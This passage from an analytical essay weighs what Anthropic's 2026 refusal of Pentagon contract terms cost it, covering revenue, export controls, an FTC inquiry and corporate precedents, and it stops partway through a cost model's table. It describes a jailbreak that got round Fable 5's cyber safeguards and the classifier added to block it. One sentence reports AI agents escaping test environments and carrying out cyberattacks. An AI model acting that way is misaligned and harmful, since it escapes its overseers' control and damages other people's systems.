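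Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI depends on how its revenue is counted. In early June Rolfes put OpenAI's run-rate revenue at $25 billion to $33 billion, well below Anthropic's $47 billion. But he estimated that Anthropic's figure would fall to $25 billion to $35 billion without the resellers' share and without sales to Amazon and Google, which are also major investors in the company. On that basis the two companies were roughly level. Even the adjusted figure would be a strong result for Anthropic, whose run-rate had been $1 billion in late 2024.

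### What else explains the growth

The simpler explanation for these numbers is that businesses wanted the product, above all for programming, though Anthropic's supporters could read them as a reward for standing firm. Rolfes gives Claude Code 54 percent of the enterprise coding market and argues that customers have built it too deeply into their development and compliance systems to replace it easily. This seems to conflict with Ramp's view that switching costs almost nothing. The two may have different customers in mind, since a bank that has rebuilt its testing process around one tool can't change tools in an afternoon the way a small company with a monthly subscription can.

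Rolfes credits Claude Code with $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue, about 5 percent of the $47 billion total, though he says the amount was growing. Companies also pay for Claude's coding ability in other ways, for example by connecting the model to their own software, so coding's full share of revenue is larger but difficult to measure.

Anthropic's models were also improving. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of practical software engineering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 percent. This gave businesses a good reason to choose Claude for coding, regardless of their views on autonomous weapons. Rolfes estimates that such leads lose half their value within six to twelve months, so Anthropic would need to renew this advantage regularly.

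Perhaps the best evidence against a large effect from goodwill is how much existing customers increased their spending. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent as of September 30, according to Rijo. As this measure is usually defined, that means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they did then. Total third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If Anthropic uses the usual definition, roughly three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue came from customers who had chosen Claude by September 2025, months before the ultimatum.

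Those customers probably bought more because they were using the model more. A business doesn't usually increase its spending ninefold out of admiration for a supplier, and even one that did would have to find something useful for the model to do. The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year also suggests heavier use. It doubled to more than 1,000 in about two months in the spring and exceeded 1,900 by the end of September.

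None of this rules out a moderate effect in either direction. The dispute might have brought in some customers and driven others away, and company-wide totals would show only the net change, mixed with growth from other causes. A proper test would compare spending on Claude before and after February 27 at companies that do defense work and at similar companies that don't. Anthropic and the cloud companies have the records to do this. Ramp's published index can't be used because it does not separate defense contractors from other companies.

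### The burst of public support

The public reacted faster than businesses. On February 28, the day after Trump's order and OpenAI's announcement of its own Pentagon agreement, Claude became the top free iPhone app. By March 5 it was the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's stores, and Anthropic said that more people had signed up on March 2 than on any earlier day, as Mathews reported. Amodei reportedly told employees in a memo that the public saw the company "as the heroes".

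These gains are real, but they come from a single week and are easy to overvalue. An app store ranking reflects recent downloads, so a company can reach first place with far fewer users than the established leader. Many people who download an app out of sympathy or curiosity also stop using it. The president had just denounced Anthropic by name, which gave the company a lot of publicity, even among people with no opinion about military contracts.

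The new users' financial value was probably modest too. Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses, and free users pay nothing. Supporters are useful to a company in a political fight, but they replace lost contracts only if they or their employers start paying. Some may have done so that spring, when Ramp's index rose. For example, an employee who tried Claude at home in March might have asked for it at work in April. But the rise is equally consistent with demand for a better coding tool.

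Anthropic also gained support from people with more influence than most app users. Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting it on March 12, and a group that included 149 former judges filed another in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The officers' support was especially valuable because the government's case rested on military need, and they argued that the government's measures would harm readiness. The briefs mostly opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, so a former judge could sign one without agreeing that a supplier should restrict how the military uses its software.

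### Staff, and what OpenAI paid for accepting

Refusing may have helped Anthropic keep its employees. According to Nolan, the company told investors in October that many of its staff had joined because of its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel that it was not living up to its values. Dropping the two restrictions under pressure could easily have made them feel that way. A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how many people would have left, and Anthropic's workforce of 5,300 at the end of September reflects its rapid growth as much as its reputation. Still, AI developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and losing a team of them could cost more than a Pentagon agreement worth at most $100 million a year.

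OpenAI gained access to the Pentagon's classified networks, on terms that it said included limits of its own, but some of its employees sided with Anthropic. On March 9, the day Anthropic sued, a group of OpenAI and Google employees asked Lin's court for permission to file a brief in their personal capacities. They warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand what AI can do. Publicly supporting a rival against an employer's new customer takes some conviction, but it is a much smaller step than resigning.

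In Ramp's index, OpenAI's share of businesses fell from 35.9 percent in January to 32.3 percent in April, after staying close to 36 percent since the autumn. OpenAI signed the Pentagon agreement during those months, so the timing fits a backlash. But it also fits the improvement in Claude's coding tools, and businesses seldom choose software for the reasons that lead people to delete an app. OpenAI's share had also peaked in August 2025, well before the dispute.

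Anthropic gained about four times as many percentage points in those months as OpenAI lost, so most of its new business customers must have either kept paying OpenAI as well or weren't paying it before. Investors did not treat any goodwill OpenAI lost over the agreement as a serious problem. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially for its own share sale on June 8, a week after Anthropic.

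## Political standing: access, regulation and investigations

A company can lose political standing even as its sales grow. Its standing depends on whether senior officials will talk to it, whether regulators treat it like its rivals, and whether it has any say in new rules. By these measures, Anthropic was in a very poor position at the end of February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that President Trump, in the post that ordered agencies to stop using Claude, called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again".

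Anthropic ran into more trouble with the government later that year, but not all of it may have resulted from refusing the Pentagon. The company had other disputes with the administration, and officials had begun to fear the models themselves. A government action resulted from the refusal only if the government would not have taken it otherwise. The best available comparison is OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day of Trump's order.

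### The thaw in April

Amodei held talks with senior White House officials on April 17, less than two months after the president said the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Ten days before the talks, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave the model to 12 partner organizations and consulted national security agencies before adding about 40 more.

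The White House led the reconciliation, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official recalled that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" but that some colleagues had wanted to give the company a chance. Anthropic had not dropped its two restrictions, and the Pentagon was still defending the supply chain risk designation in court. Officials who needed help with Mythos evidently did not see Anthropic's refusal to drop the restrictions as a reason to avoid the company.

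Anthropic may also have gained some influence over policy. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent ten weeks working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several security agencies on the approach behind an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic did not identify any provision it had changed, so its account is better evidence of access than of influence.

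### The export controls of June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around such safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

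The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

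Officials' main reason for the export controls was the jailbreak, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to it (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person familiar with the matter said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order. This was the weakest complaint, because the order was voluntary and only a week old when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

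Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak did very little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the behavior normal for any model that writes secure code.

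The government could reasonably reply that weak safeguards matter more on a more dangerous model. Nolan reported that an official told Axios the administration had left other companies' models alone because none had reached the level of Mythos. But the government would need evidence that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's special abilities, and Anthropic says it did not. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own AI testers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, an order with a 90-minute deadline was hard to justify on technical grounds.

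### Whether the refusal led to the controls

David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that anyone tying the controls to "the prior DoW/Anthropic issues" was wrong. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". These denials are weak evidence on their own, because admitting retaliation would have helped Anthropic in its lawsuit before Judge Lin.

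The events leading up to the controls are better evidence for the officials' version. That spring the administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to *Washington Post* reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic said it had quickly cut off the telecommunications company when asked. The dispute was about who could use a model with dangerous abilities, and it could have arisen with a company that had accepted all the Pentagon's terms.

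Hegseth came closest to linking the two. Two days after the controls took effect, he posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day proved it right. He was using the company's new trouble to defend his earlier decision, but he did not say that one had caused the other.

Still, the Pentagon dispute probably made officials less patient with Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan concluded that it had deepened a growing animosity toward the company among Trump's technology advisers. The official who recalled giving Anthropic a chance added that its supporters inside the administration now felt "they screwed us". Some of the distrust was partisan, since officials also complained that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the administration, could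 not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security.

OpenAI's experience that month suggests that caution was a large part of it. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's business, but its best model was still restricted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly that the process was not "optimal".

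The government treated the two companies differently, however. It made a request of OpenAI before its launch, but gave Anthropic a binding order after its launch and threatened criminal penalties. Timing explains part of this difference, since Anthropic's model was already on sale and it was too late to delay the launch. OpenAI had also just seen the government shut down a competitor's model, which must have made the request more persuasive. Sacks also claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, but a source close to Anthropic denied this.

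### How the controls ended

Amodei had ready access to senior officials during the crisis, but it still took 18 days to get the controls lifted. On June 12 he was on calls with Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among others, and they were "unmoved" by his arguments, according to a Politico account summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14. Three days later, Amodei joined Trump at a round table at the G7 summit in France, where Altman sat beside the president.

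Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" on June 26, Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a small but lasting inconvenience for customers.

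Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and Sobhan describes. The company said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with the testers and supply computing power for their research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

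These terms are perhaps the best evidence about the government's motive, because none of the published conditions mentions surveillance, autonomous weapons or the Pentagon's contract. Lutnick had leverage over Anthropic in June, since the company had just filed to go public and could not sell its best model. If the administration had wanted to use the controls to win the Pentagon dispute, that was the time to demand the "all lawful uses" term.

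Some of the terms were also close to what Anthropic already wanted. Even in its June 12 protest, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by statute. It objected that Lutnick had followed no such process. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it used powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems. Such an improvised power is a bigger risk for a company with enemies in the government, even if those enemies had little to do with its first use.

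The shutdown drew a lot of attention abroad but little support for Anthropic. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, pointed out that British hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former UK security minister, criticized Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI capacity. All three were worried about depending on American suppliers, and they didn't address whether Anthropic should limit military uses.

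### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the investigation on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so the agency had an obvious reason to investigate both.

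On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. Despite having better relations with the Pentagon, OpenAI was arguably in more legal trouble over consumer protection than Anthropic.

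On October 26, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The timing was embarrassing for a company trying to sell shares and could be read as harassment, but the agency said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, and it had been planning since at least mid-October to question top executives. Nothing about the inquiry so far suggests that Anthropic would have avoided it by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

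An incident earlier in October fits the same pattern. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-leads, responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Although the president had denounced Anthropic in February, the task force told the whole industry, not just Anthropic, to report and fix such incidents immediately.

### Regulation, political spending and the prospectus

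Sacks attacked Anthropic in 2025 for supporting AI regulation, and that support remained a separate source of friction. Albergotti's article on the export controls mentions both the company's lobbying against the administration's attempts to override state AI laws and its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

In February 2026, about two weeks before Trump's order, Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Officials who oppose such safeguards would have had reason to resent the donation even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's contract. The donation and the refusal to sign came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which did more to damage relations. But Hegseth explicitly tied the ultimatum to the contract term.

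Axios reported in October that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its political positions could bring enforcement that similar competitors do not face. The warning is partly a legal precaution, like the others in the prospectus, and doesn't show that any regulator has singled Anthropic out.

The warning is also too broad to help estimate what the refusal cost the company. "Political positions" could mean the limits on surveillance and weapons, the support for state laws or the donation. Business Standard reported that the prospectus lists Trump's February order and the June export controls together as government actions that could hurt the business. This doesn't show that they had the same cause, because investors need to know about both either way. Still, few companies tell investors that their politics may attract regulators, and the events of February made the disclosure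 reasonable.

### The Accord in September

On September 29 Anthropic joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

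This was a considerable recovery for a company that the president had sworn off in February. The document's terms apply to Anthropic and its rivals alike, as Anthropic had asked when the export controls ended on June 30. They are also closer to Anthropic's long-standing views on outside testing than to the administration's complaints about "fear-mongering" a year earlier. This doesn't show that Anthropic persuaded anyone or helped write the terms. The summer's cyberattacks by AI agents had given the administration its own reasons to want auditors.

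Anthropic's standing with the Pentagon did not recover. The government won its appeals court case defending the company's designation as a supply chain risk four days before the Accord, and Hegseth did not withdraw the designation afterward.

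## What earlier and parallel refusals cost

Other technology companies have turned down work or limited sales without facing anything like the measures against Anthropic. Four of these refusals help separate the normal cost of losing a sale from the extra cost an angry government can impose. The customers were an intelligence agency, the Pentagon, police departments and the general public.

### Qwest and the National Security Agency

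Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, is the closest precedent, because its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, also said the government had punished his company for refusing to help with surveillance. On February 27, 2001, Nacchio and James Payne, the head of Qwest's government division, met NSA officials to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to run the agency's ordinary telephones and computer networks. Nacchio later said that the officials also asked Qwest to join another program, which his general counsel considered illegal. *Nacchio affects spy probe* (Vuong, 2007) quotes Payne's account, in which Nacchio replied that he might agree if they could find a legal way to do it.

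Nacchio claimed that the NSA then withheld business from Qwest. *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* (Nakashima and Eggen) puts the lost contract at $200 million, while *Documents* (Burnett and Smith, 2007) describes the project discussed at the meeting as worth $100 million. Nacchio also said that Qwest had been in line to build GovNet, a $2 billion private government network, but that contract never materialized. Qwest was telling investors to expect at least $21.3 billion in revenue that year, so the $200 million contract would have added less than 1 percent, even if the NSA had paid it all at once.

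Nacchio made these claims while defending himself against criminal charges. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading over $52 million of Qwest stock that he had sold in April and May 2001. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison, ordered him to forfeit the $52 million and fined him $19 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Sentenced to 72 Months* (2007). Prosecutors argued that he had sold because he knew Qwest would probably miss its revenue targets. He answered that he had expected secret government contracts to make up for weak sales, and that the contracts never came because of retaliation.

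The two halves of this defense partly conflict. If Nacchio had angered the NSA in February, he had some reason to doubt by April that it would give him business. But the NSA did not award Groundbreaker until July, so he could still have been hopeful when he sold stock.

The jury never heard the retaliation claim. The trial judge ruled it irrelevant, and Nacchio called no witnesses to support his account of the expected contracts. The federal appeals court in Denver, the Tenth Circuit (2008), overturned the conviction because the judge had wrongly excluded a financial expert. But it agreed with the judge about the classified evidence. An executive who knows both good and bad secrets about his company may not trade on his view of their combined effect, so the evidence could not have cleared Nacchio even if it was true. The full court later reinstated the conviction 5 to 4, according to the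 ABA Journal's *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*. None of these rulings decided whether the NSA had retaliated.

The best evidence for Nacchio is a government memorandum summarizing interviews with the agency's lawyers. According to a defense filing quoted in emptywheel's *The Prosecutors' Response to Nacchio*, a post on a national security blog, the memorandum stated that Qwest had been denied agency work "as a direct result of Mr. Nacchio's refusal". The government disavowed the statement after his lawyers pointed it out to the judge. That is suspicious, but the memorandum remained secret, and the quotation comes from the defense, which benefited from it.

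The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", according to emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007). Emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) reports that prosecutors also produced a document listing Qwest as one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the team that won Groundbreaker. The NSA's announcement of the award, *National Security Agency Outsources Areas of Non-Mission Information Technology* (2001), does not list Qwest among the partners it names. Both documents could be accurate if Qwest was only a minor supplier.

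Qwest could also have missed out on a larger role for ordinary reasons. CSC, which led the winning team, had been the heavy favorite, and one of the teams it beat was led by AT&T, according to Nextgov's *CSC lands Groundbreaker deal* (2001). AT&T was later reported to have given the NSA its customers' call records. The NSA probably did ask Qwest for something that Nacchio thought was illegal, since an unnamed official told *The New York Times* only that Qwest had misunderstood the request. The evidence that Qwest lost a contract because it refused is much weaker.

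The February request may not have concerned Americans. Savage (2015), in *Solving the mystery of Qwest, Joe Nacchio, and the February 2001 NSA*, argues that "transit authority", under which the NSA collected foreign communications passing through American networks, better explains the request. This fits the official's statement that the agency had wanted only foreigners' communications.

The request for Americans' call records came after the September 11 attacks. Nacchio's lawyer said Nacchio refused it in the fall of 2001, after learning that the government had no warrant and did not want to seek one. USA Today, as cited by CBS News, reported that the NSA told Qwest that refusing could hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. If the report is right, this was a clearer threat than anything known about the February meeting.

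Other phone companies could not fully replace Qwest because they did not have its customers' records. But the NSA could still build a very large database without Qwest's records. USA Today's *NSA has massive database of Americans' phone calls* (2006) reported that the database held tens of millions of people's records from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth.

Qwest's refusal seems to have lasted, though it may have been interrupted. According to a draft report by the NSA inspector general, the agency asked a "Company E" for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's chief executive agreed on February 11, 2002, and the company sent a written proposal eight days later. Talks continued into 2003, but its general counsel eventually decided against helping.

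The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that Company E was thought to be Qwest. Nacchio has said he knew nothing of any cooperation during the Olympics, according to ExposeFacts' *Former NSA executive*. His successor ended the talks with the NSA in 2004.

Refusing also spared Qwest some legal trouble. Customers sued AT&T and other phone companies over their alleged cooperation, and Congress passed a law in 2008 to protect the companies from those lawsuits.

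### Google, Project Maven and JEDI

Google's refusal in 2018 began with its staff. The company had joined Project Maven in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a petition to cancel the contract. At least a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

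Google executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). Even $250 million was about 0.2% of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2018. Losing employees in a competitive market for AI researchers could easily have cost Google more than giving up the contract.

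Other large technology companies had wanted the Maven work, The Intercept (2019) reported, and Palantir took it on after Google left, according to AI News (2019). In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. That comes to roughly $255 million a year, close to Google's forecast. Although the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling, and Palantir's platform does much more than label drone footage, Google seems to have judged the size of the market well and given up a good place in it.

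In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. It is hard to count the full $10 billion as a cost of refusing, because Google might not have qualified. The Pentagon also planned to choose only one company, and Amazon was the favorite.

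Nobody earned much from JEDI. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2021. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google got a share of the Pentagon's cloud business four years after withdrawing from JEDI, but its rivals had used that time to build up their classified services.

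Google faced harsh criticism but no formal penalty. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the top US military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. The government did not declare Google a security risk or tell contractors to avoid it. Google had made its refusal easier to accept by serving out its contract and promising to continue other military work.

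Google's refusal did not last. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and that July it received a Pentagon AI agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. It signed another in the spring of 2026 despite objections from employees. Their leverage now appears limited, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The 2018 protest succeeded when thousands of employees objected and military AI was a small business for Google, but seven years later the market was much larger.

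### Facial recognition for the police

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of their facial recognition software in June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. On June 8, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On June 10, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software. The next day, Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to US police departments and would not until Congress passed a law governing it.

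The companies gave up very little existing revenue. Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to police, and press reports described IBM's facial recognition business as small. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. The companies also gave up future sales of unknown size.

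Police departments could buy elsewhere, because specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already dominated this market. Clearview, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, said that about 2,400 US law enforcement agencies used its product in 2020 and about 3,100 a year later. The moratorium may have had little to do with that increase, because Clearview was already growing quickly before June 2020 and Amazon's product did not offer the same kind of search. But the specialists clearly benefited from the fact that three of the world's largest technology companies were no longer likely to compete with them.

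One call for punishment closely resembled what happened to Anthropic six years later. Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, wrote on Twitter that the government should bar Microsoft from federal contracts for refusing to sell to the police. President Trump shared the post. The government imposed no such ban, and three months later the Pentagon confirmed its choice of Microsoft for JEDI.

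Microsoft may have been safe because so much of the government ran on its software that a ban would have been very disruptive. Its refusal also took nothing away from a federal agency, and local police departments had never bought the product, so no official had to replace it.

The limits have survived to different degrees. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, but the moratorium covers only police departments' use of Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons. Amazon said the project did not violate the moratorium. A company that draws a restriction narrowly enough can keep it for years and still sell a good deal to law enforcement.

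In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £54.7 million to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home Office, which the police can also use. The company said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not general-purpose facial recognition or a tool for mass surveillance. That is a fair reading of the commitment, but probably not what most people thought IBM had promised. Microsoft has kept its restriction best, and in 2024 it extended its ban on facial recognition for US police to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud.

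### Erotic chatbots

Companies also turn away customers other than governments. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer "erotica for verified adults". When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). A week later Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that Microsoft would not offer such a service and that other companies would build it (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*).

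OpenAI had a plain commercial motive. In *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025), an expert on dating chatbots said that ChatGPT subscriptions were not earning much and that erotic content would bring in "quick money". Microsoft, by contrast, sells its AI mostly to businesses, and an employer buying an office assistant has no use for an erotic one. Microsoft's refusal may have reassured some of these customers. It also had a large investment in OpenAI, so it stood to gain if the feature made money.

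OpenAI postponed erotica in ChatGPT from December to early 2026 while it worked on telling adults from minors, and in March it shelved the plan indefinitely. Microsoft is not known to have reversed its own refusal. Because OpenAI had not launched the feature, Microsoft lost no customers to it that winter.

Some users probably went to other companies, such as xAI, which had released a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025. But looser rules also led to investigations of xAI, which regulators in several countries opened in January 2026 after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. A company that refuses to offer a risky product loses the sales, but it also avoids the fines, lawsuits and embarrassment that the product may bring.

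### When refusing is cheap

The table compares the four cases with Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term.

| Refusal | Buyer | Could a rival step in? | What the company lost | Penalty beyond the lost sale | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | NSA | Not for Qwest's own records | Disputed; $100 million to $200 million claimed | Alleged, but no court decided | Yes, with a possible lapse in 2002 |
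| Google, 2018 | Pentagon | Yes | A $9 million contract and hopes of $250 million a year | Criticism only | No |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Police | Yes | Almost no existing sales | A call for a ban on Microsoft, without effect | Partly |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Consumers | Yes | Unknown, probably little | None known | Yes, as far as is known |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pentagon | Within months | At least $150 million of forecast public-sector revenue | Designation, boycott and civilian ban | Yes |

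Refusing hurt a company least when it had few sales to lose and the customer could easily go elsewhere. A police department that could not use Rekognition could choose from several other products, so it had little reason to fight Amazon. The Pentagon could likewise hand Maven to Palantir. When a replacement is easy to find, the company loses the sale, but the customer has less reason to be angry.

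A supplier that is hard to replace has more bargaining power, but its customer also has more reason to put pressure on it. Only Qwest had its customers' records, and for a time there was no good substitute for Claude in some classified work. These are also the two cases in which a company accused the government of retaliation. Scarcity seems to have protected Anthropic only until rivals were close to replacing Claude.

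The cost of refusing may also depend on whether a company leaves or tries to stay on its own terms. Google gave up the disputed work entirely, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon under its two restrictions. But this can't fully explain the difference in cost, because Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The refusals that cost companies little also had less effect on what their customers did. Palantir continued Maven, and the police kept using facial recognition. Only Qwest held something no competitor could supply, its own customers' records, so its refusal may have kept them out of the NSA's database. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 43 disputes in which workers, campaigners and others challenged uses of AI. Success was often partial or reversible, and it depended partly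 on whether the organization had a workable alternative to the use being challenged. They correctly cite the Maven protest as having halted Google's contracts, though the program itself continued.

Four cases can't prove any of this, because they differ in too many ways, including the product, the president, the size of the company and how publicly it refused. Anthropic's penalty could have come mainly from the officials it happened to face. Trump shared the call to ban Microsoft in 2020, but his administration did not act on it, so even having the same president doesn't reliably predict the government's response.

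These cases also all became public, usually because employees protested, a company wanted credit or somebody went to court. A supplier that quietly declines a government request and loses nothing seldom makes the news, and neither does one that loses a contract and decides not to complain. Leaving out the first kind of case makes refusing look more damaging than it usually is, and leaving out the second makes it look less damaging. Without knowing how many of each there are, we cannot say how often a refusal leads to punishment.

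## Whether the costs deter the next refusal

In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, sued the government in two courts and more than doubled its sales in a single quarter. Whether refusing now looks expensive to another chief executive depends on the kind of company they run.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a developer must accept an "all lawful uses" term or lose a contract. Its expected cost of refusing is

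C = L + q(1 − r)P − B

L is the profit the developer would have made on the contract. q is the chance that the government punishes the developer further, and P is the profit that punishment would cost if nobody stopped it. r is the share of the punishment that courts remove. B is what the developer gains by refusing, such as by winning new customers or keeping employees who would otherwise have left.

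The company refuses if V, the value it places on the restriction, is greater than C. V may be a moral value, and a dollar figure for it is artificial, but a board that knowingly gives up $50 million to keep a rule must value the rule at least that much.

The table works through two imaginary companies. Every number in it is invented.

| In millions of dollars, except q and r | Large company, few federal sales | Small company, mostly federal sales |
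|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 20,000 | 100 |
| L (profit lost on the contract) | 50 | 10 |
| q (chance of a penalty) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P (size of the penalty) | 2,000 | 40 |
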